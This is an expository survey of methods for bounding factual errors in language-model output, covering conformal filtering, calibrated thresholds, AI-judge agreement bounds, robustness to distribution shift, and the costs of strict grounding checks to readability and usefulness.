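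The simplest guarantee applies when the score of an emitted answer is a calibrated probability that the answer is correct. The error rate among emitted answers that score at least *t* is then at most 1 − *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong. Li and Song (2026) prove this bound in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*. An answer with a score of *s* is wrong with probability 1 − *s*, which is at most 1 − *t* for every accepted answer, so the average over accepted answers is also at most 1 − *t*.

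The theorem requires a calibrated score, which is difficult to achieve. A checker may give scores of 0.9 and above to answers that are right only 80% of the time. With a cut-off of 0.9, 20% of accepted answers would then be wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the score wasn't calibrated. Li and Song treat calibration as an assumption that has to be tested against a separate standard of correctness, since an answer can fit the evidence well and still be false.

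The condition also applies specifically to emitted answers. If a system drafts five answers and emits the one with the highest score, it tends to choose answers that the checker overrated. A score calibrated over all the drafts can therefore be too high for the emitted ones.

To test calibration, a team needs labelled outputs from the system it will use. With those outputs, it can get a guarantee even if the score isn't calibrated.

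### Conformal filtering step by step

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal filtering, which deletes low-scoring claims from an answer and keeps the rest. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses a model's errors on cases with known answers to set the level of caution for the next case.

A team starts with a set of prompts, say 99, like those users will send. The system answers each prompt and splits its answer into claims. The checker scores each claim, and people label it true or false.

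For each answer, the team then finds the lowest threshold at which every surviving claim is true. Suppose an answer has two true claims, scored 0.95 and 0.60, and two false claims, scored 0.80 and 0.30. The threshold has to be just above 0.80 to remove both false claims, which also removes the true claim at 0.60. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so it gets the lowest possible threshold. An answer whose highest-scoring claim is false loses all its claims.

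The team now has 99 values, one for each prompt, and sorts them from lowest to highest. If *n* is the number of prompts and *α* is the tolerable chance of an error, the threshold is the value in position

⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 99 prompts and a 10% error target, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the team uses the 90th smallest value. Suppose that value is 0.83. From then on, the system deletes every claim that scores below 0.83, and a language model joins the remaining claims into a readable text. The chance that the next filtered answer contains any false claim is at most 10%.

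The formula also gives the minimum number of prompts for each target. With 99 prompts, the strictest possible target is 1%, and the threshold is then the highest of the 99 values. A target of 0.5% requires at least 199 prompts, because with fewer the team can meet it only by deleting everything.

### Why the 90th value is enough

The proof relies on exchangeability, meaning that the calibration prompts and the new prompt were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from the same stream of questions meet this condition. It may fail for a prompt from a new kind of user, and it does fail for an answer from a language model that the team adopted after calibration.

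The new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, which is unknown because nobody has labelled the answer, but the argument doesn't need its value. Since every order of the 100 values is equally likely, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest (the method breaks ties at random). It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. If it is, it can't exceed the 90th smallest of the other 99 values, which is the threshold in use, and so the filter removes every false claim from the new answer.

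The guarantee doesn't require a good checker, either. It holds even for one of the scoring methods Mohri and Hashimoto tested, which gives each claim a random number. With random scores, though, the threshold rises until little text is left. A promised error rate therefore doesn't measure the checker's quality, and a buyer also needs to know how much text the filter deletes.

The guarantee covers the claims that pass the cut-off, so it extends to the final text only if the language model that joins them adds nothing new. Its meaning also depends on the standard the labellers used to judge claims. If they marked claims as supported or unsupported by the bank's documents, the guarantee limits unsupported claims rather than false ones.

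A team can't avoid this by requiring claims to be true while giving the checker only the documents. Li and Song use the example of asking when the baseball team with the mascot Lou Seal last won the World Series. Suppose the evidence links Lou Seal to the San Francisco Giants but doesn't mention their win in 2014. The evidence would be the same if the Giants had lost that year. A filter that relies on it has to make the same decision in both cases, so it must either delete a true answer in one or keep a false answer in the other. If people label claims as true or false, conformal filtering can still meet its guarantee, but only by deleting many true claims that the documents omit.

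The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. In practice, the team draws one set and gets one threshold, and the true error rate at that threshold may be above or below 10%. With 99 prompts and a 10% target, the true error rate lies between about 5.5% and 15.4% for nine out of ten possible calibration sets. It exceeds 10% for nearly half of all possible sets.

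### The first results

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. The prompts were requests for biographies from FActScore, real search queries from Natural Questions, and mathematics problems from MATH, for which each step of the solution counted as a claim. They labelled the claims themselves with the help of Google, because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels in earlier work.

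The best score tested was the number of times a claim was repeated across five more GPT-4 answers to the same prompt, on the assumption that correct claims recur more often than made-up ones. This measures agreement between answers, so it isn't a grounding score.

Before filtering, only 25 to 30% of the biographies were free of false claims. Filtering raised this share to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. On Natural Questions, it raised the share of answers free of false claims from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. On MATH, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed only about a tenth of the claims. The biographies lost the most claims because GPT-4 invented so much about obscure people. Newer models make different errors, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

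To test the guarantee, Mohri and Hashimoto split each dataset in half 1,000 times, set the threshold on one half and measured the errors on the other. The average error rate was very close to the target, but the rates for individual splits varied, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Each half had only 25 prompts, so this variation comes partly from setting the threshold on so few prompts and partly from measuring errors on so few.

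### Limiting the errors among accepted answers

The guarantee from conformal filtering covers all prompts, including those for which it deletes the whole answer. An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as a success. Suppose the target is that at most 10% of answers contain a false claim. If 60 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 contain a false claim, the filter has met its target, but a quarter of the 40 non-empty answers contain a false claim.

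A bank that releases or withholds whole answers will want to limit the error rate among those it releases. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. For each candidate threshold, the bank counts how many calibration answers pass and how many of those are wrong. It then calculates an upper bound on the true error rate with Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. At 95% confidence, the bound is the highest true error rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing so few errors. The bank picks the most lenient threshold whose bound is within its target.

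The next table applies this to the invented case from the discussion of labelled examples, in which 100 of 1,000 answers were bad.

| Threshold | Accepted | Bad among them | Observed error rate | Upper bound, one threshold tested | Upper bound, three thresholds tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 895 | 40 | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.2% |
| 0.7 | 785 | 20 | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 508 | 8 | 1.6% | 2.8% | 3.2% |

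If the bank wants an error rate of at most 5%, it has to use a threshold of 0.7. The observed rate at 0.5 is within the limit, but the upper bound is 5.8%. If the bank wants at most 2%, none of the three thresholds will do, even though only 1.6% of the answers accepted at 0.9 were bad. With more labelled answers, the bound would move closer to the observed rate.

The confidence level is the minimum probability that the calibration set will produce a threshold that meets the error target. If many banks followed a valid version of this procedure with a 5% target and 95% confidence, at most one in 20 would end up with a threshold whose true error rate is above 5%. This guarantee is stronger than conformal filtering's, because the true error rate under conformal filtering can exceed the target for nearly half of all calibration sets. It also requires a slightly stronger assumption, that the calibration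 answers and the future ones are independent draws from the same source.

Testing several thresholds weakens the guarantee, because each test is another chance for a lucky sample to make a bad threshold look safe. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) corrects for this by having the team list its thresholds before it sees the calibration results and divide the 5% risk equally among them. With three thresholds, each bound must hold with about 98.3% confidence, which gives the last column of the table. The threshold of 0.9 now also fails a target of 3%, so the procedure reports that the target is unattainable. The paper's pseudocode omits the division, so a team that copies it doesn't get the guarantee the paper proves.

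Wang and colleagues avoid the correction by accepting a threshold only if the bound also holds at every stricter one. They argue that the error rate typically rises as the rule becomes more lenient. A team can do this by listing its thresholds in advance, testing them from the strictest down, and stopping at the first failure. It can then use the full 5% for each test. With a 3% target, a threshold of 0.9 passes with a bound of 2.8% and 0.7 fails with a bound of 3.7%, so the team uses 0.9. A list that starts too high can leave the team with no usable threshold. If the first threshold accepts only 20 calibration answers, the bound is 14% even when all 20 are correct, so the test fails and the team has to stop.

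Both papers also give a simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*m*)) to the observed error rate, where *m* is the number of accepted answers and *δ* is the risk that the bound is wrong. It is a poor choice when error rates are low. At a threshold of 0.7, it gives an upper bound of 6.9%, compared with 3.7% from the Clopper–Pearson method.

In tests on two question-answering datasets with five language models, Wang and colleagues found that the average error rate among accepted answers stayed below the target. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, with a target of 15%, the system accepted 85% of the correct answers from the model Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 49% for an earlier method. On TriviaQA, where models answer in their own words, an answer counted as correct if software rated its similarity to the reference answer above 0.7. An answer with the wrong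 year could pass this test, so the guarantee on that dataset limits the rate of dissimilar answers and may not count some wrong answers as errors.

### When an AI judge decides the clear cases

The same bound can limit how often an AI judge disagrees with people. Dong and Shinnou let users define an error, so a team can count any verdict that differs from a person's as an error. The team then applies the threshold to the judge's confidence in its verdict, accepts the verdicts that meet it, and sends the other cases to people.

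Suppose people and a judge both label the same 1,000 outputs. At one confidence threshold, fixed in advance, the judge decides 600 of them and disagrees with the human label on 45, or 7.5%. The upper bound on the disagreement rate is 9.5% at 95% confidence, so the team can promise, at that confidence level, that the judge will disagree with people on at most 10% of the outputs it decides alone. People would have to label the other 40%. If their labels are final, the judge's disagreements affect at most about 6% of all outputs.

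This guarantee limits how often the judge disagrees with human labellers, who can be wrong. If labellers tend to overlook one unsupported sentence in an otherwise good summary, a judge that also overlooks it will agree with them. People also disagree with one another about many claims, so a judge could stay within a 10% limit on disagreement only on relatively clear cases. The less clear cases are escalated to people, who will often disagree among themselves.

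A judge can also be useless despite a low rate of disagreement with people. Suppose 2.5% of the answers that pass the bank's threshold of 0.7 are bad. A judge that calls all the passing answers good will agree with people 97.5% of the time, which easily meets the 10% limit, but it will never catch a bad answer. A bank that relies on the judge to find errors should therefore calculate a separate bound for the answers that people label bad. Because bad answers are so rare, the bank will need to label a great many outputs.

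### An average can hide a bad topic

Suppose 90% of the questions to a health chatbot are about common conditions and 10% are about rare diseases. If 5% of the filtered answers about common conditions contain a false claim, and 55% of those about rare diseases do, the overall rate is 10%. The chatbot meets its 10% target, even though a patient who asks about a rare disease is more likely than not to get a false claim. Statisticians call a guarantee about the overall average a marginal guarantee, and one that holds within each group of prompts a conditional guarantee.

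Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, studied biographies that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote of 8,516 people with Wikipedia pages. They counted a biography as acceptable if it had no more than three false claims, because the available scores were too weak to support a stricter standard without deleting most of the text. When they used a single threshold for all biographies, the error rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's page in January 2023. It was higher for obscure people, probably because language models learn less about people whom few texts mention.

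Ideally, the guarantee would hold for every individual prompt. Without strong assumptions about the data, this is possible only if the guarantee is so weak, or the filtered text so short, that it is useless. Cherian and colleagues therefore aim for a guarantee that holds within each group that the team chooses beforehand, such as medical fields or sources of questions.

The most direct way is to calibrate a separate threshold for each group. For a 10% target, each group needs at least nine prompts, and with exactly nine the threshold is the highest of the nine values. Separate thresholds become impractical when there are many groups or when groups overlap, as when a question is about both a rare disease and a child.

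Cherian and colleagues instead calculate the threshold from features of the prompt, using quantile regression. Ordinary regression estimates an average, but this version estimates the value that 90% of cases stay below. It does this by minimizing a total penalty, to which each answer adds 0.9*d* if its lowest safe threshold is *d* above the estimate, but only 0.1*d* if it is *d* below. The total is smallest when about 90% of the values lie below the estimate. If the features record which groups a prompt belongs to, this also holds within each group. To keep the exchangeability argument valid, they treat the new prompt as one more data point and try out possible values for its lowest safe threshold.

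On the biographies, this gave error rates close to the target at every level of popularity. It kept more claims about well-known people and fewer about obscure ones, so the biographies of obscure people became more reliable but shorter.

A second method varies the confidence level of the guarantee so that less text has to be deleted. Cherian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-Turbo how often people need a shingles vaccine. The filter had to delete almost the whole answer to be 90% sure that no false claim remained, but it could keep almost all of it at 63%. Their adaptive method picks a level for each prompt that should preserve at least 70% of the claims, and reports that level along with the text.

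In tests on several thousand medical questions, the reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the share of filtered answers without an unsupported claim. The level therefore works as a calibrated score for the whole answer. Li and Song's theorem assumes such a score, while this method builds one from labelled data. But a 63% chance that a medical answer contains no unsupported claim may be far below what a hospital would accept, in which case the hospital can withhold the answer based on its level.

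Better scores allow longer answers at the same reliability. Cherian and colleagues trained a weighted combination of four scores to keep as many claims as possible at a fixed level of 90%. It kept 39% of the claims on average, compared with 24% for the score based on repeated answers. Language models labeled the claims by comparing them with reference answers or Wikipedia passages, because human labels for so many claims would have been expensive. The guarantees therefore apply to the models' labels, and a doctor might judge some of the claims differently.

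### Calibrating on another model's claims

Group guarantees still assume that future prompts and answers within each group resemble the calibration data. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) tested what happens when this assumption fails.

The study took its prompts from the same three sources as Mohri and Hashimoto, but used more of them and added reference texts. It used 601 requests for biographies, each with the person's Wikipedia page; 1,000 search questions, each with a passage containing the answer; and 1,050 mathematics problems, with background notes written by GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. The reference texts were meant to be sufficient for a correct answer, so the experiments did not measure the further errors that a poor document search would cause.

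GPT-5-nano also split the answers into claims and labelled them. To check the labels, two graduate students independently labelled 200 claims from the biographies. GPT-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% and with the other on 77.0%, while the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. By this measure, it was as good a labeller as either student. But with so much disagreement, a claim that counts as factual in the study isn't necessarily true.

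In the first experiment, Chen and colleagues filtered answers from three small open models, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M. They set the threshold first on a calibration set of 50 prompts with claims from the model under test, and separately on claims that GPT-4 had written for the 2024 study and that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. When the threshold was set on the GPT-4 claims, the share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. For Qwen3-4B, the drop was largest on the mathematics problems.

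When Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, several scores from small models trained to detect whether one text supports another still met the target after the change, but they did so by deleting many true claims. They no longer met it reliably when Llama-3.2-3B wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that a team must calibrate with the same language model and checker it will use.

However, the experiment changed the labelling method as well as the language model. People had labelled the GPT-4 claims with the help of Google, whereas GPT-5-nano labelled the test claims against a reference text. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from a change in what counts as true. This makes little practical difference to a team that wants to reuse an old calibration set, since such a set may differ from its current data in both respects.

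### Injecting false claims

A second experiment kept the language model and the labelling the same but changed the mix of claims. Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote each false claim by altering a true one, then checked whether the result resembled something it might have written itself, and tried again if it didn't. The calibration set contained none of these altered claims.

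The share of answers free of false claims dropped sharply, to below the target, as the proportion of injected claims rose. This happened on all three datasets and with different models as checkers. On the mathematics problems, the share dropped quickly even when only 10% of the claims were replacements, since a small change to one number can make a correct step wrong.

The guarantee is sensitive to such claims because an answer fails if even one false claim remains. Suppose the filter removes each injected claim with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. It will then remove every injected claim from 64% of answers that have two, but from only 33% of answers that have five.

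These results are consistent with the theorem, because the injected claims deliberately break its assumption. The experiment measures how much the guarantee depends on that assumption. Although real language models don't suddenly start replacing a quarter of their true claims with convincing falsehoods, the filter had no defence against the errors that matter most, because checkers tend to miss plausible altered claims.

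The accuracy figures would be even lower if Chen and colleagues did not count empty answers as correct, as the definition of the guarantee does. At the strictest targets, the filter removes every claim from many answers, which probably explains why measured accuracy can recover there even when the test contains many injected claims. The study therefore also reports how many answers keep at least one claim, and how many of those are free of errors. A team considering buying such a filter should ask for both numbers.

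### The cost of recalibrating

The obvious remedy is to put false claims into the calibration set too. Chen and colleagues tested this on answers in which 25% of the true claims had been replaced with false ones. When they replaced only 10% in the calibration set, accuracy stayed below the target. At 25%, it rose to the target, as the theory predicts, because the calibration and test answers again had the same mix of claims. At 50%, the filter was stricter than necessary.

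The remedy left many more answers empty because the checkers gave high scores to many of the injected claims, and the threshold has to be above those scores to remove them. For example, suppose the target is 10% and a fifth of the calibration answers contain a false claim that scores 0.95. The 90th of 99 values, which sets the threshold, is then at least 0.95, so the filter deletes every true claim that scores less. The loss was greatest on the mathematics problems, where the checkers were worst at distinguishing a correct step from a slightly altered one.

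A company would also have to know roughly how many false claims to expect and what they will look like. Chen and colleagues knew both because they had injected the false claims themselves. A company that switches language models can find out by labelling a sample of the new model's answers, then calibrate on that sample without injecting false claims. It still has to notice when the answers change for other reasons, such as a new kind of question from users. If its checker can't distinguish the new errors from true claims, recalibration will restore the promised error rate mainly by deleting more text.

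## What does a stricter threshold cost in readability and usefulness?

A filter that deletes more text to keep its promised error rate leaves readers with less to use, and what remains may be harder to read. Text copied from its sources is easy to verify, but the sources were written for other readers and other questions. Simplifying, combining and drawing conclusions from the sources makes the text more useful, but a checker may reject any word or inference the writer adds.

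Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 explain the hierarchy of the Episcopal Church to a third-grader. A version made of quotations mentions a "bicameral General Convention" and an executive council for "interim years". A freer version compares the church to a big team that makes decisions together. A child can follow the freer version, but it shares few words with the sources. Godbole and Jia found that checkers often reject supported claims that reword a source freely.

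### Five ways to use a source

Worledge and colleagues distinguish five kinds of answer by how freely each may use its sources. An extractive answer shows passages unchanged, as a search engine does. A quoted answer joins word-for-word quotations with a few linking words. A paraphrased answer rewords the quotations but keeps all their information. An entailed answer can also omit information and include conclusions, as long as the quotations imply everything in it. An abstractive answer can add new claims without a citation.

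They built one system for each kind, and all of them used the same quotations for a given question. They also tested two systems that can add citations after the answer is written. In one, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's grounding check (the service described at the start) then looked for support. The other was the public version of Google's Gemini from August and September 2024.

The 480 questions came from four sources: ordinary Google searches, the same kind of search with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require combining facts from several documents, and requests for medical advice. Thirty-one paid annotators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on three-point scales. They also judged whether the citations supported each sentence, and were timed as they did so.

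| Answer | Average length in words | Sentences fully supported by their citations |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 236 | all, by definition |
| Quoted | 57 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% |
| GPT-4, citations added afterwards | 34 | 43% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% |

The shares in the table follow from the study's counts of failed sentences. Its headline figure for Gemini is slightly lower, at 15%.

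GPT-4 answers with citations added afterwards scored more than 200% higher on perceived usefulness than extractive answers, but their share of properly cited sentences was more than 50% lower. Annotators took up to three times as long to check a sentence as they did with extractive answers. The direction of the change in usefulness is more reliable than its size, because on a scale from 1 to 3 a rise of 200% would take the average from the lowest possible mark to the highest.

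Across most of the range, the conflict is milder than at these extremes. Entailed answers were two fifths shorter than quoted ones, and their share of supported sentences was only about five percentage points lower. When a quoted answer got less than the top mark for usefulness, its entailed version got the top mark 90% of the time. Support fell much further when the systems could add their own claims or find citations after writing. Most of the failures in those last two systems were sentences with no citation, so the low figures don't show that the sentences were false, or even that no source supported them.

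A strict threshold may reject an entailed answer, one in which everything follows from the sources, because real checkers are imperfect. This can happen especially when the conclusion depends on two sources together. If one document names a man's mother and another names her father, neither alone supports a sentence about the man's grandfather. Worledge and colleagues suspect that citation systems miss such support because they test sources one at a time. Raising the threshold on such a checker would remove sound conclusions as well as fabricated claims.

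### Where quotation fails the reader

The most common fault in the less useful quoted answers was wordiness. For a question about how often someone with diabetes should check their blood sugar, the quoted answer strung together nine quotations, including a description of the test strip. On questions that required combining facts, about half of the less useful quoted answers gave the facts but not the conclusion. For example, one question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer gave the directors' biographies without saying whether they did, while the entailed answer began with "No".

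On requests for an explanation a third-grader could understand, 72% of the weaker quoted answers used an unsuitable style. No threshold on support can detect this problem, because an exact quotation gets full marks however difficult its vocabulary.

Quotations save the reader time when checking. Rewording them without removing any information made each sentence take over 40% longer to verify. A reader can match a quotation against the source by eye and then check its context, but has to compare a paraphrase's meaning with the source's.

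Worledge and colleagues therefore recommend different kinds of answer for different uses. They suggest extracts or quotations for a lawyer looking for case documents or a doctor reading a patient's history, because mistakes are serious and the information is already in a suitable form. They suggest abstractive answers for slogans or party ideas. The hardest uses combine high stakes with a need for rewriting, such as turning a consultation into a clinical note or explaining a medical record to a patient. For these, they recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, with an expert still checking the result.

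### Copying in the first AI search engines

An earlier audit found a similar conflict in commercial products. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. Human annotators found that the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and that 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

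| Search engine | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences fully supported | Perceived usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Liu and colleagues found that people rated answers from AI search engines as less useful when the engine's citations were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. They attribute this to engines copying closely from web pages. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely followed pages about biological evolution, so its citations were accurate but its answer didn't address the question.

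The correlation is based on four engines whose usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 points. It also concerns citation accuracy, whereas a grounding score is closer to the share of supported sentences, which has a less regular relationship with usefulness. Among the three engines other than YouChat, those with more supported sentences were also rated more useful. The audit is good evidence that copying can produce accurate but useless answers, but it doesn't establish that support in general makes answers less useful. Both this audit and the 2024 study tested old systems, so their percentages don't describe current ones.

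### What readers reward

Newer studies have much larger samples. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 12,000 votes. For each vote, a person asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous search-based models and chose the one they preferred. People tended to prefer longer answers and answers with more cited sources.

For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim beside it. In a statistical model of people's votes, the numbers of supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly equal positive coefficients, 0.285 and 0.273. These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have appealed to voters for other reasons. Still, there is no sign that voters penalised irrelevant citations. A company that judged its answers by customer ratings alone could easily miss a decline in how well its citations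 supported its claims.

Researchers comparing scientific answers seem to have different preferences. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by researchers who had access to the cited sources. An answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that spread its citations over more varied sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Length made no significant difference.

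The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, while Hou and colleagues counted citations after allowing for how varied the sources were. People may like an answer that draws on many sources and dislike one that repeatedly cites the same few. Expertise could also explain the difference, and having access to a source doesn't mean the researchers opened it.

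The quality of citations is still uneven. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), Seo, Jeong and colleagues collected answers from ten search-based models to 11,200 questions on subjects such as medicine, law and personal finance. GPT-4o-mini judged about 761,000 citations and classed 30.6% as misrepresenting the source and 27.1% as pointing to an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Its judgments agreed well with people's on samples of 200, but the researchers could retrieve only 63% of the cited pages. These figures can't show whether citations have improved since 2023, because the questions and the definition of failure are different.

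### When a filter deletes a step

Removing individual claims can change the meaning of the ones that remain. Suppose a discharge letter reads: "She takes paracetamol for her knee. She also takes warfarin. Stop it five days before the operation." If the checker gives the second sentence a low score because the record uses a brand name for warfarin, the filter deletes it. The checker accepted the other two sentences, but "it" now refers to paracetamol, so the letter gives a false instruction.

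Filtering can also remove steps that a mathematical argument needs. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution that calculates the slope of a line in two ways, sets the two results equal and solves for an unknown. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter removed the second calculation but kept the step that uses it. Every surviving claim was true, so the answer met the filter's standard, but a reader couldn't see where the equation came from.

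Rubin-Toles and colleagues propose a stricter standard called coherent factuality, which requires each claim to follow from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. A language model first maps which claims depend on which. The filter then removes low-scoring claims and everything that depends on them, and a calibration set determines the threshold, as in ordinary conformal filtering. On competition mathematics problems, about 90% of the filtered solutions met the standard while keeping close to 80% of their claims.

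Many of the solutions were still incomplete. With an error target of 10%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the older filter, so more than a third would be of limited use to someone who wanted the solution. The study's evidence that coherent solutions are easier to check comes from language models acting as graders, which makes it weak evidence about human readers. The method also suits only texts whose claims build on one another. When the researchers tried to map biographies this way, the results made no sense.

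A filtered text can also serve as a draft. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT the coherent parts of a solution that remained after filtering and asked it to fill the gaps, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% at the strictest setting tested. With the parts left by the older filter, the error rate fell only to 26%. The completed solution contains new claims, so it needs its own check before release.

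### Protecting what matters

A filter that keeps a text coherent can still delete its most important sentence if no other sentence depends on it. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, use a threshold to prevent omissions. Their system builds a summary from a document's own sentences, so the document supports everything in the summary. A model scores each sentence for importance, and the system keeps those at or above the threshold.

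To set the threshold, a team labels the important sentences in a set of documents. For each document, it finds the highest threshold that still keeps the required share of those sentences, say 80%. With 100 documents and a tolerable failure rate of 20%, the team uses the 20th smallest of these values. If new documents resemble the labelled ones, at least 80% of summaries will then keep at least 80% of the important sentences.

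Keeping more of the important content makes summaries longer. With these settings and the best scoring model, the system removed 37% of the sentences from transcripts of companies' earnings calls. The average transcript had about 46 sentences, of which four or five were important, so the reader would still get about 29. When GPT-4o mini instead wrote summaries directly, with instructions to keep the important content, only 55 to 70% of the summaries kept enough of it. Letting the model rewrite the extracted sentences worked better and gave summaries of similar length, but the guarantee doesn't cover the rewriting.

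The method could complement a grounding check on a generated summary, but the two would conflict if the most important sentence had a low grounding score. The grounding check would delete the sentence, and the method would keep it. A hospital would do better to have a person review that summary than to apply either rule automatically.

### A higher pass rate with fewer claims

A system can improve its pass rate by writing less, even without deleting anything important. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) tested explanations of credit card recommendations. Conventional software chose the best cards for a given pattern of spending, and a language model explained the choice. The model had to list the evidence, names and numbers it used for each claim. A checker compared these lists with the software's output and deleted every claim that broke a rule.

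Gupta then let each model repair its rejected claims once. The checker sent back its error messages, the model wrote a new list of claims, and the system kept whichever list had fewer failures. Each model explained 150 recommendations. The table gives the averages per explanation before and after repair, with the number of claims written calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Share of claims that pass | Claims written | Verified claims left |
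|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.7% → 28.0% | 8.1 → 6.2 | 1.60 → 1.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.1% → 41.3% | 10.7 → 8.7 | 4.29 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.1% → 54.3% | 13.7 → 12.3 | 7.15 → 6.67 |

Claude Sonnet's pass rate rose, but its explanations contained about half a verified claim less on average. Llama's explanations lost an average of 0.71 verified claims, with almost no change in the pass rate. The rule for choosing between the two lists probably contributed to these losses, because a shorter list has fewer claims that can fail. After repair, a quarter of GPT-4o-mini's explanations had no verified claims left, a problem that also affects conformal filtering at strict targets.

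The lost claims weren't necessarily false. Nearly all the failures after repair broke a rule about which type of evidence a claim must cite. The checker also rejected 2400.0 where the software had written 2400.00. It could also miss a false statement in the prose if the model left it off its list, because it checked only the lists. Gupta tested only one subject, and a different checker might produce a different pattern. But the arithmetic applies to any pass rate, which is why Gupta also reports the number of verified claims.

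### Strictness or readability first?

One argument for putting strictness first is that the grounding check may be the only check an answer gets. *Verified Misguidance* cites earlier research for the claim that users rarely open the cited pages, though it didn't measure this itself. The Search Arena votes are consistent with that claim, and rewording makes checking slower for users who try. The company may also have to pay for an error, which can cost more than a clumsy but accurate answer. Gupta recalls that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for false information about bereavement fares that its chatbot had given a customer.

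A customer who gets nine quotations instead of a readable answer may give up, or ask another chatbot that has no grounding check. A customer who works out the conclusion alone may get it wrong, and no checker will score that mistake. In a survey of 200 people by Worledge and colleagues, respondents preferred language models for their convenience and personalised answers, but preferred search engines when the stakes were high. A system that only quotes loses that convenience and personalisation, which are the main reason for using a language model.

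Which argument is stronger depends on the harm an error would cause and on what the reader would do without the answer. A pharmacist can look up a dose elsewhere in a minute, so withholding a doubtful one does little harm. A patient who can't understand a discharge letter may have nobody to ask that evening, so withholding an explanation could do more.

People who disagree about the threshold can often agree first on what to fix. A system may reject a sentence because it contains an invented fact, or only because it is freely worded or draws a conclusion from two sources. A team can find out which by reading a sample of the sentences its system blocks. If most of them are supported, a better checker or clearer rules will improve readability without letting in more errors.

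### A minimum for each quality

If a team averaged the scores for support and readability, a fluent but made-up answer could pass. With a separate minimum for each score, an answer must meet both. Amazon's two thresholds for grounding and relevance work this way.

*Verified Misguidance* shows that averaging two failure rates can hide how models differ. GPT-5 misrepresented its source in 42.3% of citations but chose an unsuitable type of source in only 8.0%. Claude Haiku misrepresented its source in 12.3% and chose an unsuitable type in 30.1%. The models look similar when the two rates are averaged, at about 25% and 21%. If a company tolerated at most 20% on each measure, both models would fail, and the company would know that GPT-5 needs to represent its sources more faithfully and Claude Haiku needs to choose more suitable ones.

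Every extra minimum blocks more outputs. The study also judged a third quality, whether a source's purpose suited the question, and only 5.1% of citations failed on it. Its figures imply that about 47% of citations passed on all three qualities. If citations passed or failed independently, only about 2% of answers with five citations would have no failures. A team should therefore set minimums only for qualities whose failure alone would make an answer unacceptable, and use the others to choose between answers that pass.

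For a chatbot, those minimums might cover support, relevance and the number of supported claims. A minimum number of supported claims would catch the empty explanations in Gupta's test, which could fall back on a fixed template. But counting claims encourages padding, so a list of required points is safer where somebody can write one.

Readability is harder to score. A company might use a language model to rate it, but these models have their own biases. In the comparisons that Hou and colleagues analysed, Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers, while the researchers didn't. Requiring a minimum readability score from either model could make answers longer without making them easier to read. People from the intended audience should rate a sample first so the team can check whether the model's ratings match theirs.

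### Marking instead of deleting

A system can also leave a doubtful sentence in place and mark it. The argument keeps all its steps, "it" still refers to warfarin, and readers can decide for themselves. A mark would be most useful on a sentence that has a citation but only partial support. Readers can see when a citation is missing, but they have to open the source to discover that a citation covers only half of a sentence. Partial support accounted for two thirds of the failures in the entailed answers of Worledge and colleagues.

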